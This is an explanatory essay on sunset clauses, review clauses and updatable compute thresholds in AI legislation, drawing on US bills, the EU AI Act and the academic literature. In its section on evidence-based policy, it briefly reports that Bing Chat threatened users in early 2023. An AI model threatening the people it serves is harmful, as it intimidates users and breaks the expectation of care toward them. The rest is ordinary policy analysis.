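# Sunset clauses and adaptive regulation in AI law

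## Why a law might expire or be revised, and how to choose between the two

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Adaptive regulation is a broader term for regulation designed from the start to be revised as evidence comes in. Neither is new. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years at a time, and US air-quality standards come up for review every five years. Lawmakers now use both techniques for artificial intelligence because a rule written today may be wrong in two years, but waiting two years to write it may be too late.

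David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could later correct.

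The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In a 2011 essay, the legal scholar Gary Marchant gave two reasons for this "growing gap". Many statutes assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add a difficulty particular to AI, which is that even the developers may not know at first what a new system can do. Their examples of badly timed laws include the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US statute on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Such laws seldom go away by themselves because agreement on a rule is hard to reach, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change.

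An expiry date addresses the pacing problem better than it addresses the Collingridge dilemma. It can remove a rule that has proved too strict or irrelevant, but it cannot reverse the spread of a technology that took hold while a weak rule was in force.

### Does fast technology need new law?

Rapid technological change does not by itself show that the law must change. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, negligence, contract and defamation is not written for particular technologies, and that judges can extend it to new facts case by case. Statutes written for a particular technology age less well. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then cover an employee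 who checked private email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow the phrase until 2021, when it decided *Van Buren v. United States* by six votes to three.

That history also counts a little against Dickinson. Courts did repair the statute, but it took them a quarter of a century, and meanwhile the lower courts disagreed about what it meant. An expiry date would have returned the wording to Congress much sooner.

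Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that even a broadly worded statute may need revising, and uses the history of the EU's AI Act to show why. The draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, such as health care or policing, with heavier duties for riskier purposes. Its drafters meant these categories to stay fixed as the technology changed. Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model had no single purpose and could help with a diagnosis, write a story or produce software. Even a generous reading of the draft could not accommodate such a model, so the European Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament could do so easily only because the act was not yet law.

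This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts broad statutory categories. It is weaker against Dickinson, who could point out that the AI Act was a technology-specific statute and that fraud law did not need amending when ChatGPT appeared. Their disagreement depends on which harms existing law misses, or reaches only after damage that no court can undo. A drafter who cannot name such a harm has no reason to write even a temporary law.

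### What temporary law is supposed to achieve

Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent statutes differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A permanent law continues, and a temporary one ends. This default matters a great deal because passing any bill takes so much effort. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding on similar grounds, arguing that representatives would have to debate the army again and vote in view of their constituents, and that the opposition would get a regular chance to raise the alarm.

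Gersen's central argument is about learning. At renewal, lawmakers have at least as much information as they had at enactment. If their first decision was likely to be wrong, deciding in two stages makes it more probable that they end with the right policy. The argument has limits, most of which Gersen states:

- It works for questions with a correct answer given the facts, such as whether a testing duty catches dangerous models. It does not settle disagreements about what people want.
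- Where the first decision was probably right, expiry makes the legislature pay twice for the same law and gives its opponents an easy opportunity to kill it.
- Lawmakers may scrutinise a bill less carefully precisely because it is temporary, and then the better information may go to waste.

Public fear is another reason to make a law temporary. People tend to overestimate new risks that come vividly to mind, and they press legislators to respond. A temporary law lets a legislature respond now and put off any lasting commitment until the alarm has faded. Gersen does not conclude that legislators should do nothing until then, since the public may also underestimate a risk before it has materialised.

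The cost of all this is less obvious than it looks. Write *T* for the effort of passing the temporary law, *R* for the effort of renewing it after *k* years, *P* for the effort of passing a permanent one, and δ for the weight that legislators give to a cost one year away. Leaving upkeep aside, the temporary law is cheaper when

*T* + δ^*k* × *R* < *P*.

Suppose that passing or renewing the temporary law takes 70% of the effort of passing a permanent one, and that it lasts three years. The temporary law then takes less effort to enact over time only if δ is below about 0.75, meaning that legislators discount next year's effort by about a quarter or more. So short terms usually take more effort to enact. But temporary laws take less effort to maintain, because few opponents will spend money on repealing a law that is about to lapse. Gersen concludes that a temporary law could take more or less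 effort overall, but that a sunset clause clearly moves part of the burden to a later legislature.

Kysar (2011), in "Lasting Legislation", denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, a reply to Kysar, accept this for tax law but reject it as a general rule, because the answer depends on the field. Their position seems more reasonable for AI, where the facts change between one vote and the next. Still, Kysar's doubt is worth keeping in mind, because an expiry date gives lawmakers an occasion to use new information but doesn't ensure that anyone has collected it.

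### Matching the instrument to the uncertainty

Experimental legislation includes that collection by design. Ranchordás (2014), in *Constitutional sunsets and experimental legislation*, treated it as a distinct kind of temporary law, and in later articles she explains when each kind fits. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, she defines experimental rules as temporary provisions that a regulator tries on a small scale and evaluates at the end of a set period. A law with a sunset clause, by contrast, may apply to a whole country and expire without anyone having measured its effects.

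Ranchordás (2015) argues in *The Innovation State* that a sunset clause suits a disruptive technology that changes so fast that the rule may soon serve no purpose. An experiment suits a regulator who lacks information about which rule would work. It needs objective evaluation, and its results may not hold elsewhere. For technology that has not yet reached the market, a sunrise clause can make a rule take effect only at a later date and only if stated conditions hold.

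Ranchordás applies her presumption in favour of experiment when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety. Much of the dispute over the most capable AI models is about how large the risk is, so the presumption does not apply to them. It fits better for AI tools that sort job applications, for example.

The table lists the main options. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products for a limited time under supervision, with relaxed or adapted rules. In delegated updating, the legislature sets the framework and lets another body change details. In the EU, the Commission does this through delegated acts, which amend non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

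| Instrument | Uncertainty it suits | Who must act for the rule to change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Whether the rule will still be worth having in a few years | The legislature, to renew or replace it | The rule ends on the set date |
| Review clause | How well a rule works, when lawmakers agree that they need one | An evaluator reports, then the legislature amends | The rule stays as it is |
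| Delegated updating | Which number, list or definition is right within a sound framework | An agency or the Commission, within limits in the statute | The old details stay in force and go out of date |
| Regulatory sandbox | How a product or an adapted rule performs in use | The supervising authority for the trial; the rule-maker for everyone else | The trial ends and the ordinary rules apply again |
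| Non-binding guidance | What good practice is, while experts are still working it out | The body that issued it | The guidance stands, and firms may ignore it |

In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener distinguish planned from intrinsic adaptive regulation, a division that cuts across these rows. In planned adaptive regulation, a regulator has to act again before the rule changes. Their example is the five-yearly review of US air-quality standards. In intrinsic adaptive regulation, the rule adjusts without the regulator. For example, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, an emissions market of north-eastern US states, has a reserve that releases extra carbon permits when the price reaches a preset level.

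To choose between them, Bennear and Wiener first ask whether the balance of benefits and costs is likely to change considerably. If not, an ordinary fixed rule is enough. They then ask whether regulators have enough data to set thresholds now, and how politically difficult it would be to change the rule later. Automatic revision needs the data at the outset because the drafter has to write the trigger in advance. It is most attractive where a later decision would be politically difficult. Winter and Bullock propose a version for AI using if-then rules, which bind companies only after a specified event.

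An automatic trigger responds only to the quantity its drafter chose to track. No formula in the 2021 draft of the AI Act would have produced a chapter on general-purpose models, and responding to surprises of that kind requires someone with discretion. A sunset clause is only partly automatic, since the law expires on its own but legislators must decide what replaces it.

Discretion also has weaknesses, and one is that agencies can be slow to use it. Winter and Bullock favour letting an agency define "frontier model", arguing that it can update the definition faster than a legislature can. Dickinson, following the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity, argues that US rulemaking now requires so many analyses and reviews that agencies increasingly avoid it. Both can be right, since an agency may be faster than Congress and still too slow for AI. A drafter who delegates should therefore consider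 the procedure the agency must follow as well as the power it receives. Shortening that procedure carries a risk, though, because rules that officials can alter at will threaten legal certainty, as Schrepel warns.

Review clauses have a poor record in the United States. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the reviewing institutions and three goals: checking that a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons about regulation. A clause that names its goal and reviewer is more likely to work. *Evidence-First Regulation*, a paper on decisions under deep uncertainty, proposes scheduled, non-binding reviews that compare the assumptions behind a rule with what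 later happened. These reviews help with learning, but the rule still stays in force unless someone acts to change it.

Guidance is the quickest to issue and the easiest to ignore. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) considers such "soft law" already the normal way to govern new technology in the United States, partly because the First Amendment restricts formal regulation of information services.

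*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation, in which rules are revised over time, as the default for emerging technologies, but it cautions that firms may circumvent a rule. Revising the rule more often does not remove that problem, and it gives firms more chances to influence what it says.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the industry they regulate. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule may be worth millions to a few firms but cost each member of the public very little, so only the firms organise to influence it.

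Permanent rules favor companies that have already shaped the law to their advantage. Large companies can afford compliance costs that keep smaller rivals out, and to preserve that advantage they only need to block repeal, which is almost always easier than passing a law. Revisable rules give the same companies repeated chances to influence the law. An agency that updates technical details often depends on industry for expertise, and some of its staff hope to work there later.

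A sunset clause moves the contest to the legislature, where capture is still possible. Gersen points out that concentrated interests can lobby for favours when a law comes up for renewal, and that legislators can extract favours from them. A Mercatus Center study of US state legislatures interprets their sunset reviews mainly as a bargaining tool that helps part-time legislators regain influence over agencies that interest groups may have diverted from their original task. Hamilton's point about public attention still has some force, since a renewal vote is easier to notice than an amended annex. The risk of capture is therefore no general reason to prefer either permanent or revisable law. It matters more when deciding who holds the power to revise and whether outsiders can see the evidence.

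### Waiting for evidence is also a decision

A legislature might wait to regulate because early rules are so often wrong, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting leaves companies to produce the evidence. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, for example, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on the causes. Industry also employs or funds much of the research community. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

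Their proposal distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register large models or report serious incidents, because the rule produces the missing knowledge. If a process rule covers a company it shouldn't, the main harm is unnecessary paperwork.

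One objection to reporting duties is that they will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This is fair, but it assumes that policymakers read the reports without the biases that Gersen describes. The two camps also disagree less about reporting duties than it seems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, and a duty to file reports commits a government to very little. Winter and Bullock, who oppose heavy early regulation, want reporting duties too. They estimate that an abandoned US proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

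Waiting provides only some of the knowledge a regulator needs, because some comes only from building larger systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning and finds that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how fast developers may scale up a technology, adjusted as knowledge accumulates. This result is theoretical, and a real regulator would first have to measure the scale it wanted to cap. But it shows that a government can limit the pace of development while the evidence comes in, instead of having to either stop development or leave it alone.

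When a law has an expiry date, reporting duties also supply the evidence the legislature will use to decide whether to renew it. They have to start early enough for the reports to arrive before the renewal debate.

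## Writing a clause that makes an AI law expire

A sunset clause can be a single sentence, but it must specify what expires and when, who evaluates the law before then, and what happens if the legislature never votes. Section 224 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a poor model. It ended a title of surveillance powers on 31 December 2005, except for eleven provisions listed by number. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, a study of terrorism and Covid-19 laws for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) complain that such wording lists the provisions that survive, when readers need to know which ones expire.

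### What expires

The simplest choice is to let the whole act expire, as the UK did with its Coronavirus Act 2020. This makes the legislature reconsider everything. It has a serious drawback for an AI law, because the reporting duties that supply the evidence for renewal end along with the rest. Scotland's second coronavirus act of 2020 put an expiry date on Part 1 only. An AI statute could likewise make incident reporting permanent and put an expiry date on a duty whose value is more doubtful, such as a compulsory test before release.

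A law can also expire while obligations under it are still running. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 US House bill on the most advanced AI models, would make the largest developers keep audit reports for at least five years. If a drafter made the audit duty expire after three years, the clause would have to specify whether developers could then delete the reports.

A drafter can put a time limit on a power itself or on each use of it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years at a time. The FRONTIER Act would instead limit each use of a power, by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue temporary orders suspending work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final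 order after 90. The bill text that Trahan's office published (2026) allows renewal only if the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time. It also forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so an official could not keep a model off the market by issuing one 45-day order after another.

This seems the best use of expiry in any of the recent federal bills. The government can always respond to a dangerous model, but it has to keep justifying each restriction. The weakness is that the same official issues and renews the order, so the developer's protection depends largely on the courts.

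### After how long

Molloy and colleagues give three to five years as the usual reference period for reviewing a law, and advise drafters to work out when useful data will exist. Germany checks a law's administrative costs after one year, while most Australian regulations lapse after ten. Adam Thierer argued in a 2012 *Forbes* column that every new technology law should expire after 18 months, and that lawmakers could always pass it again.

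Eighteen months is too short for most of the AI duties now under discussion. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so under Thierer's timetable they would expire on the day they began.

Even three years can leave little time to evaluate a law. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first licence to hire an auditor, and the auditor would have up to six months to deliver a report. The first report could therefore arrive two years after enactment, or later if licensing was slow. A three-year sunset counted from enactment would leave Congress with two or three reports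 at most, and an evaluator with even fewer. Counting the term from the day the duty takes effect is safer.

The expiry date should be a calendar date. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 instead ended certain investigative powers on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006. Counting in sitting days ensures that the powers cannot lapse during a recess, before members have had a chance to vote, though Molloy and colleagues see no obvious reason for such a complicated formula. A drafter can get the same protection by choosing a calendar date well inside a parliamentary session.

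### Who evaluates the law beforehand

The US state sunset laws that began in Colorado in 1976 show how hard it is to secure a serious evaluation. These laws closed state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About three dozen states had adopted one by the early 1980s. In a survey published in 1990, Richard Kearney found that 12 states had since discontinued their reviews. Molloy and colleagues quote the reasons, which included the money and time that reviews took, intensive lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. A single AI statute would still face lobbying, but some of the other problems would not apply, since many states had tried to review every agency they had.

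British experience is also discouraging. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which had introduced control orders on terrorism suspects. When ministers wanted to extend its successor, the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, for five more years, a Commons committee debated the extension for 32 minutes. The 2011 act already required an independent reviewer to report every year, with each report going to Parliament. Legislators may therefore give a renewal little scrutiny even when good evidence is available.

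Molloy and colleagues chose their examples to show how clauses fail, so we can't infer from them how often reviews are poor. The cases also come from a field where governments want to keep their powers and few legislators want the blame for ending them. The legal scholar John Finn found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. An AI safety duty, by contrast, has wealthy opponents and might lapse much more easily.

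The agency that enforces the law has the best data for evaluating it, but also has an interest in showing success. A parliamentary committee has democratic authority but may divide on party lines. An independent reviewer avoids both problems but needs the statute to guarantee access to the data. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report every year on whether the AI auditors are independent of the industry.

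The statute should also list the questions the evaluator must answer. The list in Tasmania's Climate Change (State Action) Act 2008 includes how far the act has met its objects and whether its targets need further legislation. Without such a list, a reviewer can avoid the controversial parts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission found, for example, that Britain's two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act contained minimal detail and ignored the effects on equality and human rights.

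California's first law on facial recognition in police body cameras, AB 1215, had an expiry date, but the legislature ordered no study of its benefits or drawbacks. From January 2020 the law barred police from running facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on body-camera footage. The ban ended on 1 January 2023, after a bill to remove the expiry date failed in the state senate. A study would have been difficult anyway, because a complete ban on a practice produces no data about the practice. A drafter who wants to learn from a temporary ban might allow a supervised trial, or commission a study of places without a ban.

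### If the legislature does nothing

In the UK, ministers often extend an expiring power by order. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the order. Under the negative procedure, the order becomes law unless one House objects, so ministers can renew the power without a vote and the sunset clause does very little to limit it.

Congress cannot use either shortcut to extend a statute. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can change legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A temporary federal law therefore expires if Congress does not act, even when most members support the law.

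This happened to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Congress had given it ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025, when government funding also ran out. In November, Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal was still held up, partly by objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency. A month later, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) still described the act as expiring.

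Setting a law to expire at the end of the fiscal year is risky because a dispute over spending can cause an unrelated law to lapse. It can also help the law survive, because the eventual funding bill may include an extension that could not pass alone. Such extensions seldom involve any evaluation of the law.

Utah had a better experience with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024 and required some businesses and professionals to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI. The act was due for repeal after one year. In 2025 the legislature postponed the repeal to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duty, mainly to cases where the customer asks or the interaction is high-risk. This is close to what Gersen's theory of temporary legislation predicts, which is that lawmakers will return to a first attempt and correct it. However,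 a single year probably gave them little evidence of how the duty worked.

For a federal duty to report safety incidents, a clause that avoids most of these problems might read:

> (1) Section 4 expires on 31 March 2032.
>
> (2) By 31 March 2031 the Comptroller General shall report to Congress on the number and seriousness of the incidents that developers reported under section 4, the action that agencies took in response, and the cost of compliance.
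>
> (3) A developer shall keep each record it makes under section 4 for five years after making it, even if section 4 has expired.

The dates assume that the duty takes effect in 2027. The expiry date falls six months from the end of the fiscal year. Congress would have a year between the report and that date to hold a vote, but the clause cannot force one.

### When the expiring provision is a ban on state law

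Whether an expiry clause favours more or less regulation depends on what expires. If a safety duty expires after three years, companies have fewer obligations unless the duty's supporters win a vote to keep it. If the same clause applies to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, then supporters of preemption have to win the vote. Otherwise states recover the power to regulate, and companies may have more obligations.

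Members of Congress have bargained over the length of the ban since 2025. That year's budget bill at first contained a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, the Commerce Committee made compliance a condition of federal broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Negotiators then tried a five-year version. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

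The moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website called it "the total suspension of all rules" for harm by computer systems. That goes too far, since Bullock reads the text as leaving laws of general application in force. But the central complaint was fair, because an expiry date ten years away would have done little to help anyone harmed in the meantime.

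President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order on it a month later, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Unlike the moratorium, it would have imposed federal duties in exchange, including incident reports and independent audits. The draft still met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

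Bullock considered the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed, but still judged the draft harmful overall because of the preemption. The three-year ban would have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models may make stronger rules politically possible. Bullock also feared that it would lock in a framework designed in 2026. The expiry date partly addresses that fear, but only if Congress lets the ban lapse, and Congress might not. The Bush tax cuts of 2001 were due to end in 2010, but their Republican backers began trying to make them permanent almost at once.

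Temporary preemption also limits what Congress could learn. It produces evidence about the federal framework, just as a temporary duty produces evidence about itself, but it stops states from trying the alternatives that Congress would want to compare with that framework.

If Congress makes both the federal duties and the preemption temporary, the preemption should end no later than the duties. Otherwise companies could face a period with neither federal nor state rules. The clause should also specify what happens to existing state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from "continuing in effect" any law it covered. That wording could leave courts to decide whether such a law takes effect again when the preemption ends or the state has to pass it again.

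Obernolte and Trahan dropped the broad version in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026. The bill confined preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary of it mentions no expiry date. Trahan's office later said that narrowing the preemption had met the main concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill. This group, at least, cared more about the scope of the ban than its duration.

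The bill then stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that neither the new version nor the two main rival proposals would override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Time-limited preemption of state AI law has therefore never taken effect, so there is no record of how it would work.

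### Lobbying at renewal

The record supports Gersen's warning that interest groups will demand favours at renewal. States told Kearney that lobbying was one reason they abandoned their reviews. The cybersecurity act's renewal stalled partly over complaints about an agency. Anyone with enough votes to block a renewal can demand concessions in return for it, even ones unrelated to the law.

Opponents of renewal only have to block a bill, and holding the vote in public does not weaken them. Defenders of sunset clauses would do better to limit what anyone can bargain over. Canada's 2001 act fixed the wording of the renewal resolution in advance, so members could accept or reject the powers but could not trade amendments for votes. The House of Commons rejected them in 2007 and they lapsed, although Parliament restored similar powers in 2013. Congress could set up a comparable fast-track vote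 on a bill with fixed wording, though either chamber can later change its own procedures. Legislators could not then use the renewal to improve the law, as Utah's legislators did. That is a considerable drawback for AI law, where the details are likely to need correction, so a fixed-wording vote makes more sense for an emergency power than for a set of technical duties.

Longer terms also help because they give lobbyists fewer renewals to influence. A drafter can also exempt the most vulnerable provisions from the sunset. Incident reporting is one of them, because the companies that file the reports might prefer Congress not to have them.

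### Legal certainty

The other common objection is that people cannot plan around a law that may disappear. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that legal certainty does not require laws to stay the same. Some gradual or temporary uncertainty may be needed for the law to keep up with society, and a law that keeps up gives people more certainty in the long run than outdated rules do.

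The reply works well against the general objection. A company that knows a rule will end in March 2032 is arguably better informed than one facing a permanent rule that Congress might amend at any time. But the company does not know what will replace the rule, if anything. That uncertainty matters little for a duty that is cheap to start and stop, such as filing a report, but much more where compliance depends on long-term investments. The FRONTIER Act would rely on a market of licensed auditors that has yet to develop, and few people will found an auditing firm if their only source of business may vanish in three years.

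Reviving a law retroactively does not cure a lapse either. A company that shared threat data in October 2025 had to risk an antitrust claim without knowing whether Congress would later restore its protection. If companies rely on a legal protection, the drafter can reduce this problem by stating that anything done before the expiry date stays protected afterwards. For a duty that needs new institutions, a review clause or a much longer term is usually better.

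## Setting a compute threshold that can be updated

An expiry clause sends a whole law, or a whole part of it, back to the legislature, even when only one number in it is likely to go out of date. In AI law that number is usually a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under extra duties. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for the most advanced models, uses 10^26.

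### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model for them before it exists. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and developers know roughly how much they will use because they have to buy or rent the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that cloud providers could help regulators check the figure without revealing trade secrets. Using more computation also costs more, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

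For a language model, training compute is approximately

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Regulators can also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. The two methods can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both.

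Lennart Heim, a co-author of that study, and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, not as the sole basis for a developer's obligations. The same year, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that such thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, she pointed out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much computation.

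Hooker's objection has become stronger since then. Developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and by training them on text that other models wrote. Erben and colleagues accept that both practices weaken the link between training compute and capability, but still consider compute the best measure available before release. An expert group that advised California's governor reached a similar view in 2025 and recommended combining compute with other measures. SB 53 partly does this, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

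A possible alternative to compute is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on it. A better algorithm lowers the loss even when the FLOP count stays the same. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A law based on loss would also have to specify which text developers measure it on. Compute still seems more practical as a first filter.

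### Why the number goes out of date

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months (log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years). A threshold set at the level of the largest run would by then be only a tenth of the compute used in the new largest run. The argument for raising the threshold is that it otherwise covers more and more ordinary models.

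The argument for lowering the threshold is that developers learn to do the same thing with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 6², or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later.

The table combines the two rates, assuming that the largest run at the start uses 10^27 FLOP and that some dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP.

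| Years later | One-tenth of the largest run (FLOP) | Compute needed for the same capability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years the figures are about 730-fold apart, so no single threshold can track both the most advanced models and a fixed level of danger. The drafter has to choose which one to track, or whoever updates the threshold will not know whether to raise or lower it.

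The AI Act's standard mostly moves with the most advanced models, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed theirs. Yet Article 51(3) requires the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because more models will exceed it.

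Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that a capability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend against it. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models, but much less plausible for help with making a biological weapon.

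### How many models a threshold covers

By April 2025, developers had released about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also considers a frontier-relative threshold, defined by distance from the largest training run to date. A threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast.

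The contrast looks larger than it is because the fixed-threshold figures are running totals and the frontier-relative figure is annual. Fifteen models a year from 2025 to 2028 would total about 60, compared with a median of 81 above 10^26. The more important difference is that the number of new models rises every year under a fixed threshold.

The steady annual figure also depends heavily on the method. Kumar and Manning projected the total computation available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. If those proportions change, so does the count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) allows for such changes. Its median scenario has 11 notable models in 2030 trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest run, but its other scenarios have 3 and 56. A frontier-relative threshold therefore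 does not guarantee a manageable number of models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. A unit of that size could hardly examine 56 new models a year in any depth.

Both forecasts start from outside estimates of how much computation developers used. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models. According to the post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models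 might still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

If the disclosure is right, most of the 2026 Claude models apparently fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which also counts computation from later training stages. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one larger model, but its smaller models would not trigger the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report by the time of release. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have had a similar effect, leaving the Commission to designate such models one by one.

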